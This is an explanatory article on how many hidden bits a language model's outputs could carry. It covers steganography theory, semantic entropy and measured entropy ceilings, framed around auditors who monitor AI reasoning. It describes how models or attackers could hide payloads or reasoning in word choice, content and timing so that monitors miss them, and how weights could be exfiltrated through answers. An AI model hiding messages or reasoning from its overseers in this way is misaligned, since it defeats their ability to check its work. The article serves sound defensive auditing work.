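# Estimating how much hidden information a generative model's outputs can carry

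## What a hidden channel is and how its capacity is defined

A hidden channel is any feature of a model's output that can carry information its ordinary reader does not notice or should not receive. The outputs of generative models, AI systems that write text or make images on request, have many such features because the models can nearly always give the same answer in several acceptable forms. For example, a reply might use "quick" or "fast" without changing its meaning for the person who asked, but anyone who has agreed on a code beforehand can read information from the choice. Hiding a message so that nobody suspects it is there is called steganography, and the hidden message is called the payload. Measuring a hidden channel means finding how many bits of payload it can carry.

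Overseers of AI systems want to know this capacity because much of their work now consists of reading model outputs. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that it is common to have a language model review an AI agent's actions, its step-by-step written reasoning, or both. A well-hidden message would get past such a reviewer. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. A sound upper bound on the number of hidden bits would limit how much the reviewer could miss. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists finding such bounds as an open problem.

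### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories presented the standard setting in 1983. Two accomplices in separate prison cells can communicate only by letters that the warden's agents carry. The warden allows the letters on condition that he can read everything in them. He also hopes to fool the prisoners with a forgery, so they insist on being able to tell a genuine letter from a false one. They must plan an escape in letters that look innocent to him.

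Simmons (1985) had in mind the schemes then proposed for verifying a ban on nuclear tests, in which the host of the communication channel had to be able to read each message and the receiver had to be sure that nobody had tampered with it. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* describes the simplest way to cheat, which is to give every message two enciphered forms that decipher to the same text. The host deciphers whichever form arrives and finds the message he expected. The receiver also checks which form was sent, and so learns one extra bit.

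Simmons worked out how much easier the extra bits make a transmission to forge. A transmission with r bits of proof that it is genuine can carry a hidden payload of ℓ bits if the sender gives up ℓ of the r. In his example the proof is 16 bits long, so a forger who guesses at random succeeds once in 65,536 attempts. A four-bit payload would improve the forger's odds to one in 4,096.

With a language model, the sender may be the model itself or whoever controls the software that runs it. The receiver may be a person, another model or a later copy of the same model. The warden is an auditor who tries to detect or measure the payload. *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026) restates the prisoners' problem in these terms and explains that it fits because several likely continuations are equally natural at each step of writing. The choice between synonyms can therefore carry hidden information, as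 the choice between two ciphers does in Simmons's example.

### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary typically holds about 100,000 of them, according to *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token. The software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

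The procedure predates computers that could run it well. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory, Shannon (1948) produced imitation English by drawing letters, and then words, according to how often each follows the one before. Using only word-pair frequencies, he generated the sequence "attack on an English writer that the character of this".

Two settings govern the draw. One of them, temperature, changes the probabilities beforehand. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model is about to fill the gap in "The company sent a ... reply" and gives "quick" a probability of 1/2, "fast" 1/4, and "rapid" and "swift" 1/8 each. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. The probability of "quick" rises to 73% at a temperature of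 0.5, falls to 37% at 2, and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

Computers usually get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which uses arithmetic to expand a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same model with the same prompt, settings and seed will therefore produce the same text, unless small numerical differences between machines change the output. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) notes that widely deployed software for running language models works this way.

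The cover distribution is the distribution of texts that this process produces when nobody is hiding anything. A sender hides a payload by using it, instead of the generator, to determine some of the draws.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures how much choice there is in a draw. For an outcome X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

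the average number of bits needed to specify the outcome. Four equally good synonyms give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The uneven probabilities above give 1.75 bits at a temperature of 1, about 1.2 at 0.5 and 1.94 at 2. At a temperature of zero there is no choice left and the entropy is zero.

Shannon derived this formula from three requirements. One is that splitting a choice into successive smaller choices must leave the total entropy unchanged, with each later choice weighted by how often it comes up. The entropy of a text is therefore the sum of the average entropies of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. A hundred independent choices among four equally likely synonyms have a total entropy of 200 bits, enough to encode 25 characters at the usual eight bits each.

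Shannon estimated that the structure of English determines roughly half of what people write, and writers choose the rest. Most writers use that freedom to say what they mean, so not all of it is available for hiding information. Without changing the answer, a sender can use only the spare entropy, which is the entropy left once the content the task requires is fixed.

Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. For example, a generated text has its full entropy for a reader who has the model, the prompt and the settings but not the seed. If the reader also has the seed, the conditional entropy drops to zero in the ideal case, because the reader can regenerate the text.

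Mutual information is the difference between the two quantities:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Let X be the payload and Y what the receiver sees. Their mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose there are four equally likely payloads, and the sender represents them with the synonyms "quick", "rapid", "swift" and "fast". A copy editor then changes every "rapid" and "swift" to "fast". A receiver who sees "quick" knows the payload. One who sees "fast", which happens three times in four, still has three equally likely candidates, an uncertainty of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty that remains, is ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits. The payload carried 2 bits of uncertainty at the start, so the mutual information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits per word.

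The sender can do better than that. "Rapid" and "swift" are wasted on this editor, and a sender who drops them and writes "quick" and "fast" half the time each gets a full bit across with every word. Nothing beats one bit here, since only two different words ever reach the receiver. Capacity is this best case, the maximum of the mutual information over all the frequencies with which the sender might use the available inputs:

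C = max I(X;Y), taken over all distributions p(x).

Editors who follow a fixed rule are a mild case. Random errors lower the rate by more than the share of digits they change. Shannon considers a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. Its rate is 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty lowers the rate by 81 bits a second. If half the digits are wrong, the mutual information is zero, since the receiver would do as well by tossing a coin, whereas simply subtracting the errors would give 500 bits a second.

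A theorem in the same paper shows that capacity is the highest rate at which some encoding can make errors as rare as one likes. The theorem guarantees this only for long messages and does not provide the encoding, so a short answer may well carry less than its capacity suggests. A capacity also needs a unit, which for text may be bits per token, per answer or per kilobyte.

### How visible the channel is

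None of these quantities measures concealment. A sender could reach the full capacity of a channel with text so odd that the auditor stops reading after a line. The usual measure of concealment comes from Christian Cachin, a cryptographer who first presented it in 1998. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a statistical test: given a message, decide whether it came from the cover distribution, P_C, or from the distribution of payload-bearing messages, P_S. The difficulty of the test depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two,

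D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)],

which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they part. Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

Under this definition, an auditor who never accuses an innocent sender will miss at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of the payload-bearing messages. This minimum is 93% when ε is 0.1 bits and 50% when ε is 1 bit. When the divergence is zero, the auditor can do no better than guess.

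Two of Cachin's examples show that a longer payload isn't necessarily easier to detect. In one, the prisoners' ordinary letters are strings of n random bits. A sender who combines an n-bit payload with an equally long random key also produces a string of random bits, so the letter carries n bits at zero divergence. In the other, ordinary letters are random strings with an even number of ones. The sender replaces one bit with an encrypted bit of payload and adjusts another so that the number of ones is always odd. The letter carries only one bit of payload and barely changes, but a warden who counts the ones will always detect it, and the divergence is infinite.

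Modern schemes show the same split. Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, use a slightly weaker guarantee, under which no efficient test can tell text with a hidden message from ordinary model output. In tests on three language models, their method carried substantially more hidden information than seven other provably secure methods. They also observe that language models tend to produce low-entropy text, which severely limits how much any such scheme can hide.

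However, sending more bits per word can also raise the divergence, as the copy editor's text shows. Suppose the model, left alone, uses all four synonyms equally often, and the auditor reads the edited version. Ordinary text then has "quick" a quarter of the time and "fast" the rest. To send one bit per word, the sender must use the two equally often, which gives a divergence of 0.19 bits per word. In a long text, the best test will almost certainly detect the sender, because its chance of missing them halves about every five such words. To stay at zero divergence, the sender must keep to the ordinary proportions and can send at most 0.81 bits per word. An auditor who cares about undetected payloads therefore wants the maximum number of bits per word over only those ways of writing whose divergence stays below some chosen level.

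Cachin acknowledged that the definition's weak point is its assumption that the cover distribution is known. He remarks that no warden would let prisoners exchange strings of random bits. Language models reduce this difficulty, because whoever runs one can read its probabilities for each token, but they don't remove it. If the model has learned in training to hide information, its probabilities already include the hiding, and the auditor has no version without the hiding to compare them with.

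### Could carry, can pass, does pass

People who ask how much a model can hide may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ enormously.

The capacity of a hidden channel is the upper limit on how much information it could carry with the most capable sender and receiver imaginable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers this limit for theft, where an attacker smuggles out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) inside its ordinary answers. The paper relies on two limits. The outputs cannot convey a message with more entropy than they have themselves, and n uses of a channel with capacity C convey at most nC bits. If each token carries one hidden bit, smuggling out a gigabyte would take at least eight billion tokens.

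How much a particular sender and receiver can pass depends on their skill, any key they share, and the usable information, meaning the part of the information present that a receiver of limited ability can extract. An experiment that measures this amount gives a demonstrated rate, which is a lower bound because a better pair might exceed it. The demonstrated rate may be far below the ceiling. UK AISI points out that the strongest known hiding methods usually need much longer chains of computation than a language model performs internally, and considers it unclear whether a model could learn them.

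Neither a ceiling on capacity nor a demonstrated rate shows how much hidden information is passing now. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) reports early signs that current models can hide information, but notes that the field lacks general, principled ways to detect or quantify this behaviour.

In the earlier example of a hundred choices among four equally likely synonyms, the text could carry 200 bits if there were no copy editor. A sender who can only choose between "quick" and "fast", and gets the wrong word once in a hundred times, can send 92 bits. If the random generator chose the words, the reply the auditor sees contains no payload, but its entropy is still 200 bits.

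## Separating the bits a task needs from the bits it leaves free

The 200 bits in that example came only from the choice between synonyms. A sender could also hide information in the reply's length, the order of its points or the time it takes to arrive. Before measuring anything, an auditor has to decide which features of the output to count, who might be reading them, whether that reader shares a key with the sender, and what the task requires of an answer.

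### Carriers, receivers and keys

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that confines AI agents, lists the channels that stay open after the system blocks ordinary data transfers. An agent can vary the time between its calls to outside services, the length of a legitimate output, or whether it makes a call at all. It can also choose among legitimate summaries, phrasings or orderings. The design narrows these channels by releasing requests in fixed time windows and padding outputs to fixed-size blocks, but it is not meant to close them completely.

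The number of bits a carrier can hold depends on how many options the receiver can tell apart. The examples in this table treat all options as equally likely.

| Carrier | Example | Bits | Part of the text's own entropy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | one of four synonyms | 2 | yes |
| Length | a summary of one to eight sentences | 3 | yes |
| Order | ten list items in any order | 21.8 | yes |
| Timing | one of 16 distinguishable delays | 4 | no |
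| Tool calls | an optional web search, made or skipped | 1 | only if the text includes the log of calls |

A text's length and the order of its points are part of the text, so an auditor who has measured the entropy of whole texts would double-count by adding separate bits for them. Timing does add to the total, by its conditional entropy given the text.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* points out that receivers may differ in their keys, prior knowledge or computing power. For example, a note in French is useless to a receiver who reads only English. An auditor who wants an upper bound on the hidden information should assume a receiver with unlimited ability who has also seen the prompt. If the payload is independent of the prompt, seeing the prompt can't reduce how much the receiver learns from the output.

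When the sender and receiver share a key, the auditor must bound the mutual information between payload and text given that key. In Cachin's example of random letters, the sender combines the payload with an equally long random key. To anyone without the key, every payload remains equally likely after they read the letter. The mutual information between payload and letter is therefore zero without the key, but equals the full length of the payload given the key. A test that looks for a relation between payloads and texts while ignoring the key can miss the payload entirely. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, show that the key also helps with concealment, because without one, a fixed method of encoding generally cannot reproduce the ordinary distribution of texts exactly.

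### Splitting the entropy of an answer

From here on, let X be the prompt, Y the complete output and S the meaning of the output, which the auditor computes from Y by some fixed rule. The joint entropy of output and meaning expands in two ways:

H(Y,S|X) = H(Y|X) + H(S|Y,X)

H(Y,S|X) = H(S|X) + H(Y|S,X).

Anyone who has the output can work out its meaning, so H(S|Y,X) is zero. Equating the two lines gives

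H(Y|X) = H(S|X) + H(Y|S,X).

H(S|X) is the entropy of the output's meaning, and H(Y|S,X) is the entropy of its wording given that meaning. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) starts from a similar idea, that each meaning corresponds to a set of synonymous expressions. The equation requires every text to have one definite meaning. If some texts are ambiguous, H(S|Y,X) is above zero and must be subtracted from the right-hand side.

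Suppose a traveller asks whether to take the train or the bus to the airport. The model recommends the train three times in four, using one of four equally likely sentences. Otherwise it recommends the bus, using one of two equally likely sentences. The entropy of the recommendation is 0.81 bits. The wording has 2 bits of entropy when the answer is the train and 1 bit when it is the bus, an average of ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits. The total is 2.56 bits, and applying the entropy formula directly to the six sentences gives the same figure.

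With a real model, the auditor can calculate H(Y|X) from the token probabilities. H(S|X) is harder to calculate because no model outputs a probability for each meaning.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Researchers who study false answers ran into this problem first. If a model's answers to the same question keep changing in meaning, they are probably guesses, but if only the wording changes, the model's confidence may be high. In 2023 Kuhn and colleagues proposed distinguishing these cases with semantic entropy, an estimate of H(S|X). *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The researcher samples several answers to one prompt, commonly ten, groups them by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups from their shares of the sample or from the model's probabilities for the answers in them.

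Sorting answers into groups usually relies on a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies another. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) adds an answer to an existing group if the answer and the group's representative imply each other, and otherwise starts a new group.

Sorting errors move bits from one term to the other. Suppose two of the four train sentences are short and two are long, and the classifier wrongly splits them into two groups by length. The groups now have probabilities of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, and an entropy of 1.56 bits. Subtracting that from 2.56 leaves 1.00 bit for wording, instead of the correct 1.75. If the classifier instead merges train and bus into one group, the entropy of meaning falls to zero and all 2.56 bits are attributed to wording. Splitting is the worse error for an auditor who wants a ceiling on how much wording can hide,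 because it makes the ceiling too low.

Existing tools make both errors. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, paired short correct answers with long ones, such as "It is Paris" with a full sentence that names Paris as the French capital. The implication classifiers gave these pairs a mean similarity of only 0.29. General-purpose sentence encoders, which compare sentences as lists of numbers, made the opposite error, giving a mean similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which the second answer repeated the first with the key fact changed. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), a variant from November, groups answers by the distances between such lists, so it may be prone to merging answers with different meanings.

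Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to compare answers in the context of the question, and it improved existing methods of spotting wrong answers in 120 of 126 settings. But in their training data, all correct answers to a question count as equivalent. This works when a question has one correct answer, such as the capital of France. For a request to name any continent, the encoder would learn to merge seven different answers, and an auditor may need to count the choice among them.

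*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that, even with a good classifier, the method assumes sameness of meaning is transitive. In ordinary language it isn't. A quick reply is a prompt reply and a prompt reply is a punctual one, but a punctual reply need not be quick. If the software compares each answer only with a group's representative, the grouping depends on which answer came first. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) avoids that by joining every linked pair, but this puts the whole chain in one group.

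Ten answers is also a small sample, so rare meanings often don't appear and the estimate of H(S|X) is too low on average. McCabe and colleagues correct for this with a method from ecology that uses the number of species seen only once to estimate how many remain unseen. If ten answers fall into four groups and two of the groups have a single member, the basic version of the method estimates 4 × 10 / (10 − 2) = 5 meanings. On biomedical questions, their correction cut the mean squared error by more than half for all five models they tested, taking an estimate from 100 samples as the truth. Missing meanings, like merged ones, inflate the auditor's figure for wording, so it is still a safe upper bound, though a loose one.

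Human judges do not settle how to group answers either. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical answers, acknowledges that several groupings of the same answers can be valid, depending on the level of abstraction. Two replies that recommend different drugs of the same class count as one answer when grouped by class and as two when grouped by drug. If the auditor groups by class and the model chooses evenly among four drugs, the auditor counts the 2 bits in that choice as wording, though a patient would certainly call them content. The rule that computes S is part of the auditor's specification, and the estimate means little without that rule.

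### What a task needs

In Shannon's terms, the task needs none of the output's entropy, because a deterministic program that turns each prompt into one acceptable answer can do the task with zero entropy given the prompt. For example, a model that always tells the traveller "Take the train", in the same words, still gives the advice the traveller needs. All of H(S|X) is therefore spare, as well as all of H(Y|S,X).

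A model's output can have low entropy and still leave room to hide information. The deterministic model's output has zero entropy, but if the traveller would accept any of the six sentences, someone who gained control of the choice could send log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits with each answer. Probabilities describe what a model ordinarily does, so to say which bits a task needs, the auditor has to add either a standard of quality or a limit on what the reader can work out alone.

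In *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) use answer quality to separate the bits a task needs from the bits it leaves free. They study models that hide reasoning steps in choices that are equally good from the user's point of view. In their tests, a sender may encode a payload only if the answers stay good, because they argue that training would otherwise eliminate the habit. They measure quality as the share of cases in which GPT-4 prefers the answer to a reference answer from an older model.

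That idea gives a ceiling for a chosen standard q:

C(q) = max H(Y|X), taken over all ways of answering whose average score is at least q.

If a judge gives the train answers a score of 1 and the bus answers 0.6, a sender whose answers must average 1 can use only the four train sentences, which carry 2 bits. A required average of 0.9 allows the bus answers a quarter of the time and raises the capacity to 2.56 bits. Below about 0.87, the requirement no longer limits the sender, who can send the full 2.58 bits. This method counts anything the judge ignores as free. On mathematics questions, Roger and Greenblatt scored only how good the working looked, not whether the final answer was correct.

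Wang and Moulin consider a stricter case, in which the sender starts from a given text and must stay close to it. If nobody alters the sent text in transit, and it must have exactly the ordinary distribution, the capacity is the largest possible entropy of the sent text given the original, subject to a limit on the changes. For an original made of random bits, a sender who may change one bit in a hundred can hide 0.08 bits per bit of text. Changing one in ten allows 0.47, and changing half allows a full bit. When half the bits may change, the original no longer matters, and the capacity equals the entropy of ordinary text. The same is true of a language model that writes its own answers, since it has no original to stay close to. If its answers only have to keep their usual distribution, it can use all 2.56 bits of the airport answer, including the choice between train and bus.

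The other route starts from the reader. Suppose a prompt contains a long multiplication and four possible results. The correct one follows from the prompt, so an answer that states it conveys zero bits in Shannon's sense. A reader who cannot do the multiplication starts with an uncertainty of 2 bits and ends with none. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* builds on a measure that captures this, known as predictive V-information, where V is the set of prediction methods the reader can use. For a correct result A, it is

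H_V(A|X) − H_V(A|X,Y),

where H_V is the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any method in V can achieve. In the example the difference is 2 bits. An auditor can count these as the bits the task needs and treat the rest as spare. The line moves with the reader, because someone who can do the multiplication needs nothing from the text.

### Payloads in the content

An auditor who counts only the bits in wording will miss bits hidden in content. In *Semantic Steganography* (2024), the payload determines which entity a sentence mentions, such as Las Vegas, and the language model then writes the sentence with its ordinary sampling, so all the hidden bits are in H(S|X). Roger and Greenblatt also tested hiding bits in content. One of their senders opened each answer by stating an age from 0 to 63, which gives 6 bits, and another chose among 16 introductions, which gives 4.

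Many ordinary requests leave far more room for hidden information. McCabe and colleagues assembled 131 questions with more than one correct answer. One asks for a piece by Beethoven, who wrote several hundred. The question with the most correct answers had 722, enough for a reply of a few words to carry 9.5 bits. They also drw 100 replies to each question from GPT-4o-mini and had a person sort them by meaning. The number of different answers the model gave to a question had little to do with how many were correct. The model's semantic entropy is therefore a poor guide to how much a sender could hide, unless the sender has to match how often the model gives each answer.

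A request for a 100-digit prime number is an extreme case. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ such primes, so the choice of one can carry about 324 bits, or 40 characters, even if the wording is completely fixed. The user has no reason to prefer one prime to another.

If the user wants the prime for encryption, it also has to be unpredictable. A deterministic answerer would fail, so this task does need entropy. Creative work also needs variety, though less strictly. *Intent Factored Generation*, which proposes a way to make models' outputs more varied, treats higher semantic entropy as an improvement. The bits that meet these needs can also carry a hidden message, because an encrypted payload looks random and so supplies the variety the user asked for.

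### Does a payload make a text more complex?

All of these quantities describe distributions, whereas a measure of the information in a single text would not depend on what else the model might have written. Grünwald and Vitányi's *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains the standard candidate, Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and stops. The first million binary digits of π have very low complexity because a short program can generate them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. No program can compute K for every text.

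Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, presents a theorem about what hiding does to this number. Let M₁ be an original text, P a payload, M₂ a rewritten text that carries P and keeps the meaning of M₁, and n the combined length of the two texts. Then, according to the theorem,

K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n),

where O(log n) stands for a term that grows no faster than the logarithm of n. A random payload of 1,000 bits would make the text about 1,000 bits more complex, however cleverly the sender spread it out. Auditors would at least know that every payload leaves a trace, even if they could only approximate its size.

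The proof depends on how Shportko defines sameness of meaning. Two texts M₁ and M₂ have the same meaning if there is some description S from which a program of constant length can rebuild either of them, so that K(M₁|S) and K(M₂|S) are both O(1). The proof extracts the payload P from M₂, then recovers S from M₂ and uses it to rebuild the original text, M₁. M₂ would therefore contain all the information in both M₁ and P. Because the payload is independent of the original, their complexities add. This step uses the standard rule that K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x) up to a logarithmic term, as given in *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009).

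The mistake is in recovering S from M₂. The definition provides a short program that turns the description into the text, but not one that does the reverse. For example, a short program can print the first line of an encyclopaedia, but nobody can rebuild the encyclopaedia from that line.

Without this step, the theorem fails. If S is M₁ and M₂ written one after the other, a short program can print either text from S, so any two texts have the same meaning under the definition. The sender could then discard M₁ and transmit only the payload, so that M₂ = P. This satisfies all the theorem's conditions, but K(M₂) is only K(P), with all of K(M₁) missing.

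Also requiring that a short program recover the meaning S from each text could repair the definition, but it would limit the payload P to a constant number of bits. Short programs would lead from the original text M₁ to S and from S to M₂, and the extraction program would lead from M₂ to P. The two texts would then have equal complexity up to a constant, and P would already be recoverable from M₁, although it is supposed to be independent of M₁. Counting also gives a constant limit. Fewer than 2^(c+1) programs are at most c bits long, so fewer than 2^(c+1) texts can be within c bits of a given meaning, and choosing one of them conveys less than c + 1 bits.

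Real meanings do not determine wording this closely, and Shportko acknowledges that the definition is idealised. For the reply with a hundred free choices among four synonyms, rebuilding the exact text from its meaning typically takes about 200 more bits.

A version that allows for this keeps only the requirement that the meaning be recoverable from each text. Since M₂ then yields both S and P, its complexity is at least K(S) + K(P), assuming the payload is unrelated to the meaning. The complexity of the original is K(S) + K(M₁|S), where the second term is the information in its wording. Subtracting gives

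K(M₂) − K(M₁) ≥ K(P) − K(M₁|S) − O(log n).

The payload has to raise the complexity only if it holds more information than the wording it replaces. If the original wording holds 200 bits, a 150-bit payload need not raise the complexity. If the original always used the first synonym on the list, its wording held almost no information, and the same payload would add about 150 bits.

Ordinary sampling resembles the case with 200 bits. A model sampling at temperature 1 fills its free choices with random bits from the generator, and a sender can put encrypted payload bits in their place. If the draws keep their usual proportions, the texts follow the cover distribution exactly. Their average surprisal (the average of −log₂ of each text's probability) is then the same as for texts without a payload. Their average complexity is also the same, and *Information vs Dimension* (2024) gives the general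 rule that average complexity equals entropy up to a constant. Pang and Bai measure a hiding scheme's efficiency by dividing the number of payload bits by the text's total surprisal, and this ratio cannot exceed one.

Wang and Moulin's example of random bits shows that the original theorem can be far from correct. A string of n random bits has a complexity of about n. A sender who may change a tenth of the bits can hide about 0.47n bits in the string, and the result is again a string of n random bits. The theorem implies that this new string has a complexity of at least 1.47n, but a program that quotes it needs little more than n bits.

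Shportko also tested a colour code, in which the sender inserts words that evoke a colour without trying to match ordinary sampling. The coded sentences scored higher on a surprisal-based measure than their paraphrases. Extra surprisal can expose such a sender, but not one who replaces only the model's random draws, because that adds no surprisal.

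## A ceiling from the entropy of the output

An auditor who can read a model's token probabilities can calculate an upper bound on how much information its outputs could hide, without knowing the hiding method. The bound is H(Y|X), the entropy of the complete output given the prompt. It includes choices of both content and wording, so the auditor doesn't have to sort outputs by meaning first.

### Adding up the tokens

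Nobody can list all the answers a model might give, but the auditor can sample some. At each step of a sampled answer y, the auditor records the entropy of the distribution from which the software drew the token, and then adds up these values:

h(y) = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₍<t₎) log₂ p(v | x, y₍<t₎),

where t runs over the positions in the answer, v runs over the vocabulary, and y₍<t₎ is the text before position t. The marker that ends an answer is also a token, so the sum includes the choice of length.

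Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, point out that h(y) is an unbiased estimate of the entropy of the whole answer. With m sampled answers, the estimate and its standard error are

Ĥ = (1/m) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) and SE = s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the h(yᵢ). In the airport example, suppose the first word settles the recommendation. That word has 0.81 bits of entropy. A train answer then adds 2 bits and a bus answer adds 1, so the two kinds of answer score 2.81 and 1.81. Weighted three to one, they average 2.56 bits, which is the correct entropy. Fifty samples, the number Yang and colleagues used for each prompt, would give a standard error of about 0.06 bits.

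For a figure that covers many prompts, the auditor should first average the answers to each prompt and then calculate the standard error from the spread of those averages, because even ten answers to one prompt give little information about other prompts.

A method that takes less computation records only the surprisal of each token drawn, −log₂ p, and skips the sum over the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues warn that averaging surprisals underestimates the entropy on small samples, although for long answers they use the text's log-probability, which is the same quantity. The average equals the entropy in expectation, but on small samples it is usually too low. Suppose one token has a probability of 99% and the only other token has 1%, which gives an entropy of 0.081 bits. The surprisal is 0.014 bits for the common token and 6.6 bits for the rare one. In ten draws, there is a 90% chance that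 the rare token never appears, which makes the estimate less than a fifth of the true value. In long texts these errors largely cancel.

To get a rate per token, the auditor should divide the total entropy by the total number of tokens. Averaging the rates of individual answers can badly distort the result. If one answer has 20 bits in 10 tokens and another has 200 bits in 1,000 tokens, their rates average 1.1 bits per token, but the rate for the two answers combined is only 0.22 bits per token.

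### Measured values

In 2023 Roger and Greenblatt calculated this sum for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta. On AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, the answers averaged 783 bits and 1,274 characters, or about 0.6 bits per character. On a set of mathematics questions they averaged 521 bits and 807 characters, a similar rate. This puts the ceiling at about 600 bits per kilobyte. The hiding methods they tested mostly conveyed fewer than 3 bits per kilobyte after the text was paraphrased.

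The mean of 783 bits has a reported margin of ±34 bits. This is probably the standard error over the 256 instructions, which would make the standard deviation between answers about 540 bits. Some prompts must therefore allow far more than the average, and an auditor who wants a limit for single answers should report a high percentile as well as the mean.

The sampling settings change the ceiling. A higher temperature raises it, as in the synonym example, and top-p truncation lowers it. Truncation keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With the earlier probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 for "quick", "fast", "rapid" and "swift", a top-p of 0.7 leaves only "quick" and "fast", at 2/3 and 1/3. The entropy falls from 1.75 bits to 0.92. The auditor has to use the probabilities after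 truncation, because those are the ones the sampler uses.

The values in the table below come from three papers. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) used GPT-2, a 2019 model with no chat training, to continue passages of web text. *L²·M = C² Large Language Models Are Covert Channels* (Gaure, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million token distributions by prompting Llama 2 for a humorous story in the style of Shakespeare. Pang and Bai gave ordinary instructions to three newer models of about seven billion parameters each.

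| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Entropy, bits per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.0 | none | 5.86 | Yan and Murawaki |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.1 | 0.95 | 1.15 | Gaure and colleagues |
| Qwen2 | 1.0 | none | 1.56 | Pang and Bai |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.0 | none | 0.82 | Pang and Bai |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 | none | 0.62 | Pang and Bai |

The comparison is rough, since the prompts differ and the models split text into tokens differently. The entropy formula that Pang and Bai print also can't have produced their figures, because it never exceeds 0.53 bits per token. But dividing their reported payloads by their reported utilisation gives 0.81, 1.61 and 0.68 bits for Mistral, Qwen2 and Llama 3, so their figures are probably ordinary entropies.

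Much of the gap between GPT-2 and the others probably comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Yang and colleagues measured this effect in Llama 2 and Llama 3. They express entropy as an effective number of choices per token, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is the entropy in bits. Assistant training cut the number of choices by a factor of two to five overall, or 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of an answer, the number could fall from 12 to 1.2, which reduces the entropy from 3.6 bits to 0.26.

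The prompt also affects entropy. In the same experiments, entropy usually started lower when the prompt contained more information, and it usually fell further as the answer went on. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found substantially lower entropy per token when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, concentrate their entropy in a small share of tokens. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) analysed 45.9 million tokens from three such models and found that the vast majority had negligible entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they often send the reasoning in different directions. An auditor who skips the rare high-entropy positions will therefore set the ceiling too low. Gaure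 and colleagues left out the 0.6% of distributions with more than 1,024 possible tokens, which averaged about 7.5 bits each. Those positions add about 0.045 bits per token, or 4% of the total.

A reasoning model can have a high ceiling per answer even when its rate per token is low, because it writes so many tokens. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) collected 2,000 reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, averaging about 11,000 tokens each. Even at half a bit per token, a trace of that length would have a ceiling of about 5,700 bits, seven times the 2023 figure for a chat answer.

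### Why the entropy is a ceiling

Let M be the payload, chosen independently of the prompt, and K the key that sender and receiver share. The receiver knows the prompt X and the key, and sees the output Y. What the receiver can learn is

I(M;Y|X,K) = H(Y|X,K) − H(Y|X,K,M) ≤ H(Y|X,K) ≤ H(Y|X).

The first inequality holds because entropy is never negative, and the second because knowing the key cannot increase the average uncertainty about the text. If the texts that carry a payload follow the cover distribution exactly, H(Y|X) is the entropy the auditor measured. This limit applies to any encoding and any key length.

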